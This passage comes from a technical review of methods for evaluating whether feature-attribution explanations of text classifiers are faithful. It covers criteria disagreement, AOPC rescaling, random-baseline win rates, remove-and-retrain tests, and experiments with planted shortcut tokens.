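| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion. The first row contains exactly the leave-one-out scores, so leave-one-out has a perfect infidelity score here and the worst score on the other two criteria. The classifier is artificial, so the proof doesn't show how often the criteria disagree like this in practice.

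Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices that every criterion makes:

- **Which inputs to compare.** Comprehensiveness removes the rationale, while sufficiency removes everything else.
- **What counts as success.** For comprehensiveness, a large change in the output is a success. For sufficiency it is a failure.
- **How to combine the results.** Infidelity averages squared errors. A related criterion, faithfulness correlation, checks only whether forecast and observed changes rise and fall together. Doubling every score would leave the correlation as it was but ruin a perfect infidelity.

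They reconstruct eight criteria in these terms and conclude that all eight test whether an explanation makes a correct claim about the model, but differ in which claim they test. On this view, the criteria disagree because they measure different things, not because of measurement error. Averaging several criteria would cancel out some measurement error, but it doesn't remove differences in what they measure, which is a reason to be wary of overall scores like Brinner and Zarrieß's.

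Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a criterion by what the explanation is for. Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling people why the bank refused them credit. The procedure groups related facts about the applicant into factors, uses Shapley values to divide among them the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would.

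The law intends these notices both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants understand where they fell short. These purposes can conflict. If either of two factors would have been enough for a refusal, Shapley values would credit both, which helps someone looking for discrimination but could mislead an applicant who fixes only one. Leave-one-out would score both at about 0, so there would be no reasons to state in the notice.

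Choosing by purpose works less well for a developer who wants to find whatever is wrong with a classifier and doesn't yet know what to ask.

### Scores that depend on the classifier

A single criterion can also mislead when the explanations come from different classifiers, as in the benchmark of reviews and abstracts. Edin and colleagues studied the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a version of comprehensiveness that removes words one at a time in order of rank and averages the drop in the classifier's output over all the steps.

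One paper starts with two linear models, whose correct attributions can be read from their weights. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing its features in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

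The highest score a ranking can reach also depends on how the features interact. In a toy model, no ranking scores above 0.60 when the features can stand in for each other, as "brilliant" and "superb" can, but the best ranking reaches 0.925 when the same features work only in pairs.

The highest possible AOPC differs at least as much between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

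The proposed remedy rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could get for that model and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For the invented review, the AOPC limits are −0.13 and 0.30. Leave-one-out gives five words the same rank and puts "dull" last. If we break the ties by the words' order in the review, its AOPC is 0.23, which looks low but becomes 0.85 after rescaling.

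Finding the limits exactly means trying every order of the words, of which there are 720 for six words and 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds up the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five partial orders was usually enough, but news articles needed 1,000. When five were kept, a 100-word text took about a minute on a fast chip, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes.

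Edin and colleagues tested twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods, including leave-one-out. They did not test self-explaining models. Rescaling the faithfulness scores hardly changed which methods did best on a given classifier, but it often changed which classifiers seemed to have the most faithful explanations. Rankings before and after rescaling correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 1.0 for classifiers. The researchers also found eleven published studies that compared unscaled scores across models.

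Rescaling doesn't remove the circularity, because the upper limit is found by searching for the order that scores best on the removal test. It is also hard to apply to a select-then-predict rationale, which has no order.

### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty tackle a different weakness, which is that a score of, say, 0.62 could be no better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20 percent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

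retention = (s(R alone) − s(empty text)) / (s(x) − s(empty text))

Retention measures how much of the model's rise in probability over an empty text remains when the model is given only the words in the explanation. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. The same calculation is then done for 50 random sets of the same number of words, and the win rate is the share of these sets with lower retention than the explanation. If 46 of the 50 have lower retention, the win rate is 92 percent. Since the random sets are as incomplete as the explanation, the comparison should cancel out much of the effect of unfamiliar text.

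Each test was run twice, once deleting the other words and once filling the gaps with passages from other texts in the dataset, after screening out words that indicate a label. The tests covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets with 500 texts each, and attributions from attention and gradients. They did not cover leave-one-out or any self-explaining model.

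Changing how words were removed could reverse a test's verdict. For attention in Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86.4 percent when words were deleted and 42.6 percent when the gaps were filled. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the rates were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. Basu and Chakraborty suggest trusting a result when both versions agree and treating the difference as uncertainty when they don't, which seems sensible.

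With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50 percent, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful". The word is too strong for half of them, which were within five points of 50 percent. But some were much worse than random, such as gradients in GPT-2 on sentence pairs, which had a win rate of 29.5 percent.

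Results for single texts were less conclusive. With a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, the words LIME picked did significantly better than random words on 11.4 percent of the texts, while those picked by attention, gradients and Integrated Gradients did not do so on any.

Win rates can also have a maximum below 100 percent. If we keep one word of the invented review, "brilliant" is the best possible choice, but a random draw picks "brilliant" or "superb" a third of the time and ties with it. Ties count as losses, so no explanation can average a win rate above 67 percent.

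*ICE* also compares faithfulness with plausibility. For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty correlated each text's win rate, their measure of faithfulness, with the overlap between the attribution and the words that people had marked. The correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, with 351 to 493 texts in each, so an attribution's agreement with people did not indicate how faithful it was by this measure.

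This result fits the older warnings about judging explanations by how sensible they look, but it comes from one dataset and two attribution methods. One of the three models was GPT-2, which classified only 31 percent of the sentence pairs correctly with the standard prompt, about what guessing would give. People had marked the evidence for the right answer, and there is little reason to expect a model that can't find the answer to rely on that evidence.

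### Removing words and training again

Another way to deal with unfamiliar text is to train a new classifier on texts with the words already missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Applied to text, it works as follows:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the words of every training and test text.
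2. Replace the top-ranked tenth of each text with an uninformative symbol.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training texts and measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those from removing random words.

If the attribution found the important words, accuracy should fall faster than with random removal.

Hooker and colleagues showed with images that much of the accuracy lost in an ordinary removal test can be an artefact. Their network recognised 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet pictures, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels. New networks trained on such pictures recognised 63.53 percent, so only about 13 of the 76 points lost at first were due to missing information. With retraining, the basic gradient methods they tested did no better than a random ranking, though two methods that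 combine many noisy estimates did much better.

The obvious objection is that the retrained network isn't the one that needed explaining. Suppose a classifier relies only on "brilliant", and every review that contains "brilliant" also contains "superb". An attribution that names "brilliant" is correct. After removal and retraining, the new classifier learns to use "superb" and does just as well, so the test counts the correct attribution as a failure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

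Hooker and colleagues accept that the model has changed. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs informed the original model, while unchanged accuracy could mean either a bad attribution or redundant data. But even a fall isn't conclusive, because a method that ignored the classifier and picked the most informative words in the dataset would do very well. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes the test as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features than of a particular model's behaviour.

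*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) proposes a recursive version of ROAR for redundant data. Its example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method ranks "great" first and "movie" second, ordinary ROAR masks both and leaves "liked", which is enough to classify the review. The recursive version masks "great", retrains the classifier, and computes new attributions, which should now rank "liked" highly.

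Attention, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients were tested on eight datasets with an LSTM and RoBERTa, though attention was tested only on the LSTM. No method was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and was rarely worth it. On medical records about diabetes, which are highly repetitive, gradients beat random masking only in the recursive version of the test.

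The recursion strengthens the first objection, though. After the first round, the attributions describe the retrained classifiers, so the final result measures how well a method explains a series of models, only one of which is the original.

Leave-one-out was not included, presumably because it would take too much computation. The Anemia records in the data average 2,267 tokens, so each record would need more than 2,000 forward passes in every round. Pham and colleagues did include leave-one-out in their retraining tests on short film reviews, described earlier.

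Retraining has its own problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. The same can happen with words. For example, an attribution might correctly mark "superb" before "script" in positive reviews and "dull" before "ending" in negative ones. The masked texts then read "■ script" and "■ ending", and the new classifier can learn from the position of the mask, so accuracy stays high and a faithful method gets a bad score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores also have a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is.

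ROAR doesn't suit self-explaining models well. Hooker and colleagues advise that if a model limits which inputs it uses, the experimenter should mask the ignored ones before retraining, so that the new model can't start using them. For a select-then-predict model, that means masking every unselected word, even though the selector read those words. And a model with a complement predictor has already trained on something like ROAR, because its selector learns to choose words so that another network can't predict the label from the rest.

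### Planting the answer in the data

All these tests rely on a guess about what a correct explanation would look like. An experimenter can avoid guessing by adding a cue to the training data, checking that the classifier learned to use it, and seeing which explanations identify it.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up tokens to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments with labels for toxicity. They used three types of shortcut:

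- **Single token.** One token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context.** These tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and their order determines the class.

They inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, labeled the copies according to the rule and added them to the original data, making each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the two tokens into some original texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative alone.

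Two checks established that the classifiers trained on the mixed data relied on shortcuts. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, they were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right on 50 percent of those texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

The table shows the share of shortcut tokens among each method's top-ranked tokens, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. SST-2 has short film-review texts, and IMDB has reviews about ten times longer.

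| Network | Method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: order | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| | Integrated Gradients (mask symbol) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
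| LSTM | Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| | Integrated Gradients (zero vector) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. Small settings also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered the result to between 0.34 and 0.46. These figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences mean little, but most of the gaps are large.

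Bastings and colleagues tested neither leave-one-out nor any self-explaining model. Leave-one-out should find both tokens of a two-token shortcut, because deleting either one breaks the rule. It did so in Delaunay's test with code words, although that test put the rule in the model's instructions instead of its training data. Single-token shortcuts might be slightly harder for leave-one-out to find, because the labels on the altered copies are unrelated to the original sentiment. About half the time, the rest of the review supports the same class as the token, so deleting the token may leave the prediction unchanged.

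### Planted articles and select-then-predict models

Zhou and colleagues tested select-then-predict models on 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, so that nothing in the text predicted the class. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so a classifier with high accuracy must be using the articles.

The random labels matter because, without them, a network may have more than one way to classify correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers assumed the background was the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those photographs could do well with the background alone, the animal alone or both, so the experiment had no single correct explanation. *AttributionLab*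 (2023) reports a similar problem with images that had useful objects planted at both the centre and the edge. A network with 100 percent accuracy used only the objects at the edge.

Attention did badly on the beer reviews. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received only 8.6 percent of the attention, although the classifier was over 97 percent accurate. Zhou and colleagues then trained the original select-then-predict design and HardKuma to keep between 7 and 15 percent of the text. Both selected articles almost perfectly, except that HardKuma tended to pick the first few words of every review when set to keep the least text.

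In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The models were again over 97 percent accurate and kept almost only articles. However, the original design in particular missed some informative articles and kept some uninformative ones. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the informative articles made up about 4 percent of the text and some models had to keep up to 9 percent. The original design still did markedly worse than the best possible selection of the same length.

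A reader of such a rationale would think that articles throughout the review mattered. This is a real fault in a method whose main appeal is that its rationales are faithful by construction, but it is milder than encoding, which Zhou and colleagues did not find in their experiments.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out on text, and it would probably do poorly on their reviews. Every article in a positive review is "the", so deleting one leaves plenty of others. Negative reviews could be even harder, because a classifier might predict "negative" whenever "the" is absent, and then deleting words from a negative review would change nothing. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where several methods detected the presence of a watermark more readily than its absence.

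### Data with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops, with random labels. With no cue to learn, no position or token should rank highest more often than chance.

They applied six post-hoc methods to BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, and trained each network ten times. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, so this study also tested neither leave-one-out nor a self-explaining model. For each method, they recorded the position of the top-ranked token and measured how far those positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the commas and full stops, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, with a strong bias towards the start of the text in ModernBERT. LIME scored 0.23 for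 BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT.

Some of the patterns in the explanations may come from the networks. If a classifier trained on random labels happens to react most to the first token, an explanation that points to that token is faithful. But the six methods gave different patterns for the same networks, so the networks can't be the whole cause.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't identify the most biased method. Kamp and colleagues found values close to 0 for every method on sequences of unique punctuation marks. This is only limited evidence against the two tests, because a classifier that has learned nothing changes its output very little whatever is removed from its input. But it does make the usual tests no help with a poorly trained model, which a developer might particularly want to understand.

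A second experiment joined three sentences that all described causes and effects, in all six possible orders. Both networks detected causal text with an F1 above 0.98. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, the explanations should point to it wherever it appears. With BERT, the explanations pointed to the last sentence slightly too often, especially for texts without causal language.

### From planted cues to natural ones

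Natural shortcuts can closely resemble planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Like the tokens in the planted ordered pair, "3" and "10" mean little separately or in the wrong order. A developer who suspects this kind of shortcut can reasonably choose a method by how well it finds the planted version.

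These results may not extend to other shortcuts or to ordinary texts. In Bastings and colleagues' table for the LSTM on long reviews, gradient × input was perfect with the single-token shortcut but found only 35 percent of the tokens with the token-in-context shortcut. Madsen and colleagues consider planted cues the most valid of the earlier approaches, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts that contain them. An explanation method could then work on the planted texts and fail on ordinary ones.

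Planted cues are also unusually clear evidence for a label. A classifier trained with a made-up token that always determines the label is likely to rely on that token alone, whereas ordinary evidence is weaker and spread across many words. Detecting a planted cue is therefore an easy test, so failing it is good evidence against a method, while passing it is weaker evidence in the method's favour.

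Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run. Developers first train a model that is certain to use a known feature, then check that their explanation method finds it. An employer worried about a résumé classifier could train a second classifier on data where an invented club name determines the recommendation. Leave-one-out would very likely find the name. It might still miss gender bias in the real classifier, because several items on a résumé can each reveal the applicant's gender.
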